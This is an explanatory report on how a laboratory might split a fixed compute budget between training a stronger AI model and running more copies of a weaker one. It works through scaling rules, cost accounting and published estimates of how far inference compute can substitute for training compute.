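# Stronger AI researchers or more of them: dividing a fixed compute budget between training and inference

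## The choice between a larger model and more copies

AI systems now do parts of scientific and technical research, such as reading papers, writing and running code, proposing experiments and drafting proofs. Most of them are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Producing a model, called training, takes computing power (compute), and so does running the finished model, called inference. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, while more inference compute gets more work out of an existing model. Anyone with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between the two.

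Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, describes a team deciding whether to buy a larger model or run its current one many times. In a research version of this choice, a laboratory has 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to spend over a year. Under a training-heavy plan, it spends 10²⁵ on training a model and 10²⁴ on running it. Under a running-heavy plan, it swaps the two amounts.

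The training-heavy plan produces a model with about 290 billion parameters and leaves enough inference compute to run roughly 1,700 copies for a year, where a copy is one instance of the model working on a task. The running-heavy plan produces a model with about 91 billion parameters and leaves enough for roughly 55,000 copies. The laboratory has to judge whether 55,000 weaker researchers would get more done than 1,700 stronger ones.

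### What training and running cost

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text with about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. During inference, the parameters stay fixed while the model generates a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

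Kaplan and colleagues also set out the arithmetic that turns these quantities into costs. To process one token, a model with N parameters uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 2N operations. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how every parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again. So each training token costs 2N + 4N = 6N. With D training tokens, the two rules are:

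- training compute: T ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute per token: about 2 × N

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the same compute for forward and backward passes in large models with short inputs. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token. Training it therefore took as much compute as generating about a trillion tokens. In general, dividing the training rule by the per-token inference rule shows that training a model takes as much compute as running it over 3D tokens, three times the text it was trained on.

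Both rules are approximations. The running rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and that compute grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted compute equals 2N once the text reaches 12 times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). For a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192, this happens at about 98,000 tokens. A research agent working with a large code base or many papers can reach that length, and each token then takes twice the compute the rule gives. The training rule covers learning from existing text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and the developer rewards the good ones, requires additional compute.

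### Why strength costs copies

A developer who trains a larger model has to decide how much more text to train it on. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find which combination of size and data gives the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training compute. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and their result is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter.

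With D = 20N, the training rule becomes T = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of T/120. Ten times the training compute therefore gives a model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten), which needs about 3.2 times as much compute to generate each token. With the same inference budget, a laboratory can then run about a third as many copies at the same speed. With a hundred times the training compute, it can run a tenth as many.

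The table gives the compute-optimal sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The last two columns apply the running rule to them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per generated token | Tokens from 10²⁴ FLOP of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 × 10²² | 10 billion | 205 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50 trillion |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 trillion |
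| 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 trillion |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10¹² | 0.5 trillion |

The square-root rule accounts for only part of the difference between the laboratory's two plans. The running-heavy plan has ten times as much compute for inference and uses 3.2 times less compute per token, so it produces about 32 times as many tokens (55 trillion against 1.7 trillion). The headcounts above assume that a copy uses a billion tokens in a working year.

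The factor of 3.2 depends somewhat on the estimation method. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and found that a tenfold rise in training compute multiplied the best model size by 2.9 to 3.2. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues implied 5.5, which would leave only 18% as many copies. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training schedule, which the earlier experiments kept fixed regardless of the amount of data. They tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the existing 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task while using a quarter of the compute per token.

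*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) refitted the original data under three readings of the models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time and changed little with compute. This supports the original analysis, but it is weak evidence about far larger models because the data stop at 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that their fit overstates the best model size at high budgets. If so, training a stronger model reduces the number of copies that can be run by somewhat less than the rule implies.

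Many developers now deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more tokens than this so that they are small and take little compute to run, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this pattern to be consistent. The square-root rule still holds as long as the ratio is the same at every scale. At 200 tokens per parameter, T = 1,200N², and ten times the training compute still gives a model 3.2 times larger. The rule fails where data cannot grow with the model. If D is fixed, ten times the training compute gives a model ten times larger, which uses ten times as much compute per token. For language models published since 2012, Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference is usually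 close to the square root of the training compute, with a good deal of variation.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

The rules so far assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepInfra, a hosting company, reports in *How Mixture of Experts Models Changed LLM Economics* (2026) that DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token, and that Kimi K2.6 has a trillion, with 32 billion active. For such models, N in both rules is the number of active parameters. One token from DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore takes about 10¹¹ operations, around a thirtieth of what a dense model of the same total size would need.

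The saving in actual running costs is often smaller. The chips must hold every expert in memory, including those a given token doesn't use, and reading parameters from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute, offers a rule of thumb for cases where the user wants text quickly and the input is short. In those cases, a model that activates one eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) argue in *The qs Inequality* that the advantage often disappears at inference, especially with long texts, because the idle experts take up memory that the system needs for the text it is working on.

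If the copies can work slowly, the operator can process many requests together. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck again, and the active parameter count gives roughly the right cost. These models therefore suit research that can wait overnight better than work in which a person waits for each reply.

### Three uses of inference compute

The laboratory also has to decide how to spend its inference compute once it has a model. It can run more copies, each on a different task or a different part of a project. It can let each copy think for longer, which means that the model generates more intermediate reasoning before it commits to an answer. Or it can make repeated attempts at the same task and keep the best. The total is a product of all these choices:

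I ≈ 2N × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

Suppose the budget is one billion tokens and each copy of the model generates a token every 5 milliseconds, about the speed at which one hosting company was serving a 70-billion-parameter model when Epoch AI looked at it. A hundred copies could each spend 10 million tokens on a different question and finish in about 14 hours. They could instead all attempt the same question and produce a hundred candidate answers in the same time. A single copy spending all one billion tokens on one question would need 58 days. All three require the same operations, apart from the extra computation for attention over long texts. Extra chips would shorten the first two but do little to speed up the third, because each token depends on the ones before it. Emadi therefore warns that a total token count hides an important difference between parallel work,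 which can save time if the hardware is available, and serial work, which generally cannot.

More copies help only if the project can be split into parts that can proceed separately, and repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the good one. Emadi notes that many studies generate, say, 100 answers and count a question as solved if any of them is right, but a user receives only one answer and doesn't benefit from a correct one that the system failed to choose.

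Research tasks provide some direct evidence about the effect of longer thinking. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and in a fourth set-up that used still more tokens. The model's score, which measures how efficiently its research uses compute, rose with the number of tokens. The fourth set-up cost 53% more than maximum effort and was 1.38 times as efficient, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain over maximum effort.

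The three uses compete for the same budget. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes an extreme case: if a developer gets its extra capability by spending 100 times more inference compute on each task, it can run the new model on only 1% as many tasks at once. Increasing capability this way also reduces the number of copies, and does so more steeply than under the square-root rule, where a hundredfold increase in training compute cuts the number only to a tenth.

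### Training once and running many times

Once a developer has trained a model, it needs only the chips to run a second copy, whereas educating a second chemist costs about as much as educating the first. Epoch AI calls this property of models "train-once-deploy-many" and points out that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, while running one copy takes a few dozen.

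The property also means that doubling a developer's chips could more than double its total output, because the developer can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them to use. The human economy also benefits from better methods, but it cannot copy its workers. Epoch AI's argument assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work. This is doubtful for research, where copies may duplicate each other's work or wait on the same experiment.

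The chips that trained a model can then run it, and some very large estimates of the number of copies rely on this. The essay *Scaling inference* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The compute rules give a much smaller number for the laboratory's 290-billion-parameter model. Its training compute is enough for about 17 trillion tokens of inference, or 17,000 copies for a year. Reaching Karnofsky's figure would require a far larger training run, or copies that use far fewer operations in a year.

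Headcounts of this kind are uncertain, partly because they depend on how many tokens a day's work is assumed to take. Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could have run in about September 2025. It put the capacity of the company's inference chips at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, close to the laboratory's budget for the whole year, and the compute needed by its GPT-5 model at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. From these estimates and usage figures, it calculated that OpenAI could generate around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would correspond to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers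 the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that the model could do. The laboratory's assumption of a billion tokens per copy-year equals 4 million a day for 250 days, which is within the range from the software tasks. Its two headcounts are uncertain in the same way. The ratio of 32 between the headcounts is more certain because the assumed tokens per year cancel out, provided that the weaker model does not need many more tokens than the stronger one to do a day's work.

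## Defining the research output and counting the budget

Whether 55,000 weaker researchers would get more done than 1,700 stronger ones depends on what the laboratory wants from them. A group screening candidate battery materials wants as many reliable results as it can get, while a group trying to prove a conjecture wants one proof, and a second adds little.

### Many results or one

Output is additive when its value is roughly the sum of many separate results, such as routine analyses, replications or bug fixes. It is best-result output when its value depends on the single best one, such as a proof, a working drug or a design that beats all earlier ones.

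When output is additive, a strong copy must produce 32 times as much as a weak one for the two plans to match, because the running-heavy plan has 32 times as many copies. If a strong copy finishes ten routine analyses a week and a weak copy finishes two, the weak copies produce 110,000 a week in total and the strong ones 17,000.

For best-result output, the laboratory needs to know the chance that at least one copy succeeds. If each of n copies succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose every copy makes one attempt, the quality of attempts follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the strong model's average is two standard deviations above the weak model's. The table shows what happens as the quality needed for success rises.

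| Quality needed (standard deviations above the weak model's average) | Expected successes, 1,700 strong copies | Expected successes, 55,000 weak copies | Chance of at least one success, strong | Chance of at least one success, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,430 | 8,730 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 3 | 270 | 74 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.016 | 90% | 1.6% |

At the lowest standard, the weak copies produce six times as many successes. That is a large advantage if each additional success adds value, but not if the laboratory needs only one. At the highest standard, the strong copies will probably succeed and the weak ones almost certainly won't. The weak copies outnumber the strong ones 32 to 1. Each attempt by the strong model is about 5 times as likely to succeed at the lowest standard, but about 4,700 times as likely at the highest, which far outweighs the difference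 in the number of copies.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, where exceptional attempts become rare very quickly. In some fields, they may become rare more slowly. If the chance of success falls as a fixed power of the quality needed, the strong model has the same advantage per attempt at every level of quality, and if that advantage is below 32, the weak copies do better however hard the problem is. So harder problems favour the strong model only if the weak model's chances fall faster than the strong model's. The example also assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a success, and both assumptions often fail.

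Many projects combine the two kinds of output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes a chain of steps: designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test it, catching bugs and adding it to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so ten times as much code is worth little if testing can't keep up. OpenAI also warns that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A laboratory should therefore count something close to what it values, such as accepted results.

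### When the result has to arrive

A laboratory with a fixed set of chips can't run a model until it has finished training it. If the chips work at a constant rate all year, the training-heavy plan spends about 332 days on training and leaves 33 days for research. In those 33 days the laboratory could run about 19,000 copies of the strong model at once, which would do as much work as 1,700 copies running for a year. Under the running-heavy plan, training takes 33 days, and the laboratory then runs about 60,000 copies of the weak model for eleven months. A laboratory that needs a result by June would get none from the training-heavy plan.

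Serial work makes this worse: a billion-token line of reasoning, which takes one copy 58 days, can't finish in 33.

Without a hard deadline, the laboratory can weight each result by its value on the day it arrives. If a result loses 10% of its value every month and each plan produces results evenly once its model is ready, an average result is worth 53% of its starting value under the running-heavy plan and 30% under the training-heavy one. The strong copies must then produce about 1.8 times as much as they would have to if timing didn't matter. Renting more chips for a shorter time reduces this loss of value. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to think training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, which would rule out the 332-day run.

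### What belongs in the budget

The two plans so far contain only one training run and the tokens the copies generate. A real project has more costs.

| Item | What to count | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Learning from text and all later training, including reinforcement learning | Training |
| Failed and preparatory runs | Small trials, restarts, models that never go into use | Training |
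| Synthetic data | Every sample a model generates for training, including discarded ones | Training |
| Helper models | Models that teach the main model or score its attempts | Training |
| Running the researchers | All tokens read and written, including those in failed attempts | Running |
| Checking | Tests, proof checkers, model reviewers, hours of human work | Running |
| Computer experiments | Simulations, data analysis and trial training runs that the AI researchers order | Its own line |

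Final runs can be a small part of development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at about 10% to 23% at three companies. Those figures measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations may be higher. The rest also includes basic research and models that the companies never released, so a laboratory shouldn't just multiply the compute for its planned run by five or ten. It should at least allow for failure. If one run in five fails at the end and the laboratory has to repeat it, the expected compute is 1.25 times that of a single run.

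The 6ND rule covers only pre-training, the initial training on text, so compute for reinforcement learning has to be estimated separately. Epoch AI notes that pre-training once made up 90% to 99% of all training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that by 2025 xAI had used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training for its Grok 4 model. For a model like that, the 6ND rule gives only about half of the total training compute.

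Much of the compute used for reinforcement learning goes to running the model. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training, or 77% of the total. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than training does, so it can take up most of the chip time without making up most of the operations. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume lower chip utilisation for it than for pre-training.

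Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The compute spent on discarded samples counts too. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says that a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100.

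The European Commission's total is still not a full research budget, because it leaves out evaluations, exploratory research, the training of teacher models, and reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's published estimates of training compute also leave out synthetic data. Published figures for "training compute" may therefore cover different things, so a laboratory that uses one needs to know which items it includes.

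Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that leading AI companies are short of compute for experiments, so every AI researcher they run takes compute from the experiments it would order. It concludes that if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the companies should not run any copies of it.

That conclusion treats ideas as the only thing a copy contributes. At OpenAI, agents do little high-level planning, but by mid-August 2026 they were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, much of it coding, troubleshooting and monitoring runs. Still, more researchers of any kind are likely to run more experiments, which adds to the competition for compute. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, although the company's compute had also grown. Pure mathematics may need almost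 no compute for experiments. In chemistry or biology, much of the experimental cost is laboratory time and materials, which the budget has to record in money or hours.

### Inference during training and at deployment

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both involve running a model, so the laboratory needs a rule for which inference counts as training. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when a model answers a request, from inference during training, when a developer runs a model to get better outputs and then trains a model on them. Inference during training counts toward the training budget, T, and inference at deployment counts toward the inference budget, I.

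The laboratory spends compute on inference during training once, and every copy of the model benefits afterwards. It spends compute on inference at deployment for every task, but it can vary the amount, for example giving a hard mathematical problem 1,000 times as much as a simple one. A laboratory that moves a tenth of its deployment compute into training can still complete as many tasks as before if the improved model needs 10% fewer tokens to do each one equally well.

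Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. During training, it used its neural network to search through possible moves, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured. DeepMind repeated this cycle over 29 million games. The finished program had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched during play and 3,055 when it didn't, which is still professional level. The searches in the 29 million games count as training, but a search during a later match counts as running. Go has clear winners, which makes good training data easy to identify. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to use this cycle successfully on language models.

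### When training costs are sunk

A training cost is sunk when the laboratory has already paid it and can't get it back, so it shouldn't affect decisions about what to do next. The laboratory must count training in the cost of a plan when choosing that plan means paying for the training.

Whether the laboratory has already trained the models can change the answer more than any other entry in the budget. If it has to train whichever model it uses, it can run 1,700 strong copies or 55,000 weak ones, so a strong copy has to be 32 times as productive as a weak one for the two plans to break even. If it already has both models, it can spend all 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on running either, which gives about 19,000 strong copies or 60,000 weak ones, and the ratio falls to 3.2. If it has only the weak model, the strong plan must still spend compute on training, and the ratio is about 35.

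Sometimes only part of a model's training compute belongs in the research budget. A company that will train a large model for its customers anyway should count only the extra training its research project needs. A laboratory that adapts a model with freely downloadable parameters should count the adaptation but not the original training. A budget for a future run should leave out compute already spent on failed runs but include compute for the failures expected in that run.

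### Accounting errors

Token counts are a common source of error in comparisons between models of different sizes. At equal tokens, the laboratory's larger model gets 3.2 times as much compute as its smaller one. A chart that compares such models with tokens or attempts on its horizontal axis has this problem. Multiplying each model's tokens by twice its active parameters corrects most of the error and may change the ranking. Developers of closed models often don't publish parameter counts, and compute can then only be estimated as a range.

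List prices are also an unreliable measure of compute. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 instances of its coding agent for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens. The bill was $1.3 million, but he said it would have been about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive mode. Faster service may tie up more hardware, but we can't tell how much from the price alone. Prices also cover more than compute. Epoch AI, using figures reported near the end of 2025, puts Anthropic's revenue for the year at $4.5 billion and the cost of the inference compute behind it at $2.7 billion.

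Even the cost of rented chips is only a rough measure of compute. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training, so 10²⁴ FLOP costs anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. If compute is measured by price, a method becomes "more efficient" after a price cut, even though the models and the number of tokens haven't changed. A buyer who pays by the token does have a budget in money and should compare prices, but the result won't show which approach uses less compute.

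Leaving checking out of the budget makes large numbers of low-compute attempts look better than they are. Suppose the 91-billion-parameter model makes 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, and the 290-billion-parameter model reads them all to pick the best. A model uses about as much compute to read a token as to generate one, so the checking takes 3.2 times as much compute as the attempts, and the total is 4.2 times the compute for the attempts alone. If a person checks instead and takes ten minutes per attempt, the work takes 167 hours. People may also have to help before there is anything to check. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

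The same problem arises when a cost per success covers only the successful attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines one of its cost measures as the inference cost of the average AI attempt that solves a task, divided by the human cost of the same task. This suits its purpose of tracking a trend, but a laboratory also pays for the failures. If half the attempts fail and all cost the same, each success costs twice as much as that measure implies, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

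## Measuring how much inference compute replaces training compute

The laboratory's inference-heavy plan has a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute. It is better only if the weaker model can match the stronger one's results with less than ten times the inference compute per task. The exchange rate, c, is the number of factors of ten of inference compute needed to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute at equal output. If c is 0.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 3.2 times as much inference compute to do a task equally well. If c is 1, it needs ten times as much, and if c is 1.5, about 32 times. Finding the best split of a whole budget from c takes a further step.

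A graph makes the idea easier to see. Put training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, both in factors of ten, and join all the combinations that reach the same score. The result is an equal-performance curve, and its steepness between two models is the exchange rate:

c = log₁₀(I_weak ÷ I_strong) ÷ log₁₀(T_strong ÷ T_weak)

Real curves bend, so the exchange rate c changes along them. An estimate of c is therefore of little use without the range over which it holds, called the span of the trade.

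### How to take the measurement

1. Choose models that differ in training compute and in as little else as possible, ideally from one developer and one date.
2. Run each model on the same tasks at several levels of inference compute.
3. Convert the inference to FLOP, including whatever the checking uses.
4. Plot each model's score against its inference compute, pick a score that both models reach, and read off the two budgets.
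5. Put the budgets into the formula, then repeat at other scores.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60% using 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, and a weaker model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 2 × 10¹⁷ to match it. The weaker model had a tenth of the training compute and needs ten times the inference compute, so c is 1 at that score. At 70%, the stronger model needs 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per question and the weaker one needs 10¹⁸, which is 25 times as much, so c is log₁₀ 25, or about 1.4. If the weaker model never reaches 80%, however much inference compute it uses, c is undefined at that score.

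For small differences, you can also estimate c by dividing the score gain from ten times the training compute by the gain from ten times the inference compute. If those gains are 20 and 15 points, c is about 20 ÷ 15, or 1.3.

Step 2 can go wrong in two ways. The first is comparing models on different tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a human would cost for the same work. If a newer model uses more compute because it takes on bigger tasks, the increase is not evidence about c. The second is treating different kinds of inference as one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel attempts, step-by-step revision of an answer, and longer thinking inside the model. An exchange rate for one may not hold for the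 others.

### The first estimates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the earliest clear measurement. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, which combines self-play and search as AlphaGo Zero does. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512 and measured playing strength. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut inference compute by about 15 times at equal strength, so c was about 1.18. This trade was possible until the search was down to a single position.

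Jones was surprised that inference compute and training compute could easily replace each other, because he had thought of inference compute as much "cheaper". His explanation was that a search during a match only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended this to several techniques two years later, and most later discussions start from their estimates. They fitted curves to published results for four techniques and defined each span as the range in which the marginal exchange rate stayed better than 6 to 1. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

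| Technique | Evidence | Largest trade in training compute (factors of ten) | Largest trade in inference compute (factors of ten) | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 in weak play, 0.7 in strong play |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | Image models | about 1 | about 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
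| Many attempts, cheap checking | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Many attempts, only a few checked | Programming | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The first and third techniques reduce inference compute by using more compute for training. They couldn't reduce training compute at the time, because developers were already using as little as their models' performance allowed. Only tree search and repeated attempts let a laboratory train less and run more, as the running-heavy plan requires.

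The programming entry is the largest and the least certain. Its data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated very many candidate programs. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data to get a span of six orders of magnitude, and they expressed low confidence in the result. Performance on mathematics problems levelled off after a certain number of attempts, and they suspected that programming would do the same.

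The spans of different techniques can add up. In Hex, combining tree search with changes in model size gave a span close to the sum of their separate spans. But techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two or three factors of ten at most, unless checking the output takes little compute. For language tasks, they estimated that one or two factors of ten of inference generally replace about one factor of ten of training, which puts c between 1 and 2. Current models get much of their extra performance from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, but Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for it because they found too little data on how it scales.

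Later authors have taken quite different numbers from this work. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats the exchange as one-for-one, so that doubling training and halving inference leaves performance unchanged. In Forethought's essay on inference scaling and governance, Ord counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training, which makes c about 1.4. He later took Jones, as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, to have found that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training, or c = 1.5. Jones's own figure gives only 225 times the inference (15 × 15) for 100 times the training.

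### A comparison at equal total compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a Google language model, PaLM 2-S\*, with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition problems in high-school mathematics. Both models had the same amount of training text, so the larger one needed 14 times as much compute for training and for each token at inference. The larger model gave one answer to each question, while the smaller one could use the compute saved on training to revise its answers or to search among many, with a second model scoring the results.

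How much extra inference the small model gets depends on how many tokens the developer expects to generate. For a model M times larger, Snell and colleagues give the small model's inference multiplier as:

M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens) × (M − 1)

The first term covers the extra compute needed to run the larger model, and the second covers the extra compute needed to train it. With M = 14, the three cases they tested give the following results.

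| Inference tokens per training token | Small model's inference, compared with its own single answer | Compared with the large model's single answer | The small model wins if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

On easy and medium questions, the small model generally won when the inference load was low, which suggests a c below about 1.1. When the load was heavy, larger models often did better, because the small model then had hardly any more inference compute than the large one. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

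Several features of the test favoured the small model. The large model got no extra inference, although it might also have improved with some. The team fine-tuned the small model to revise and check answers. They also did not count the compute used to judge how hard each question was, which took 2,048 sample answers per question. The true c on easy questions could therefore be higher than the measured value.

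With a good checker, inference compute can replace a large amount of training compute on suitable problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model, helped by search and a model that scores each reasoning step, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best method varied with the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem, so the result can't be used as a general rate for trading training compute for inference compute.

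### An estimate from reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, make inference compute easier to vary. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla used them in his August 2026 analysis for MIRI, where he was a fellow. He combined test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He then grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

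Ruiloba Portilla's main comparison uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach a score of 0.70, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude and says it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the ratio is about 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

The 1.16 figure is still based on tokens, whereas c is based on compute. If the stronger models use 3.2 times as much compute per token, as the square-root rule implies, the weaker models need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute as the stronger ones, and c falls to 0.66.

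It is uncertain how much computing a smaller model saves per token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). Reading from memory also narrows the gap. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and counted the time spent reading stored information about earlier tokens as well as the time spent on arithmetic. Doubling a model's size increased the amount of stored information by only 18%. If reading it took up all the time, a model 3.2 times smaller would produce tokens only about 1.3 times faster.

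| Cost of the weaker model's tokens | Extra inference it needs for equal score | c |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the stronger model's | 14 times | 1.16 |
| 1.3 times cheaper (memory is the whole cost) | 11 times | 1.04 |
| 1.4 times cheaper (as with the gpt-oss pair) | 10 times | 1.01 |
| 3.2 times cheaper (square-root rule) | 4.5 times | 0.66 |

This range is wide enough to reverse the laboratory's decision. With ten times the inference compute, the running-heavy plan would complete about 2.2 times as many tasks as the training-heavy one at c = 0.66, but only 0.7 times as many at c = 1.16. A laboratory should therefore measure how much hardware time its own models need per token, especially for long answers, where attention adds to that time. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters gained more from an increase in size than from longer thinking, and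 that counting operations alone had made small models look better than they were.

The training side of the ratio is uncertain too. Ruiloba Portilla's groups each span half an order of magnitude, so two groups that start one order of magnitude apart can contain models that differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. With the square-root rule, c could be from about 0.3 to 1.8. The group averages are unlikely to be at those extremes, but most training figures for closed models are estimates.

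Mixed release dates are a bigger problem. Methods improve so quickly that a newer model may need far fewer tokens for reasons unrelated to its training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. That is nearly a ninefold drop in eight months, not much smaller than the 14-fold difference in the GPQA comparison. If the models in the lower training group are newer on average, their better methods offset part of the loss from less training, and the estimate of c is too low.

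Each token group also has its own ten best models, so the curves don't track a single model as it uses more tokens. The group at a million tokens may contain more reasoning models than the group at 100,000, which would make extra tokens look more useful than they are and again push c down.

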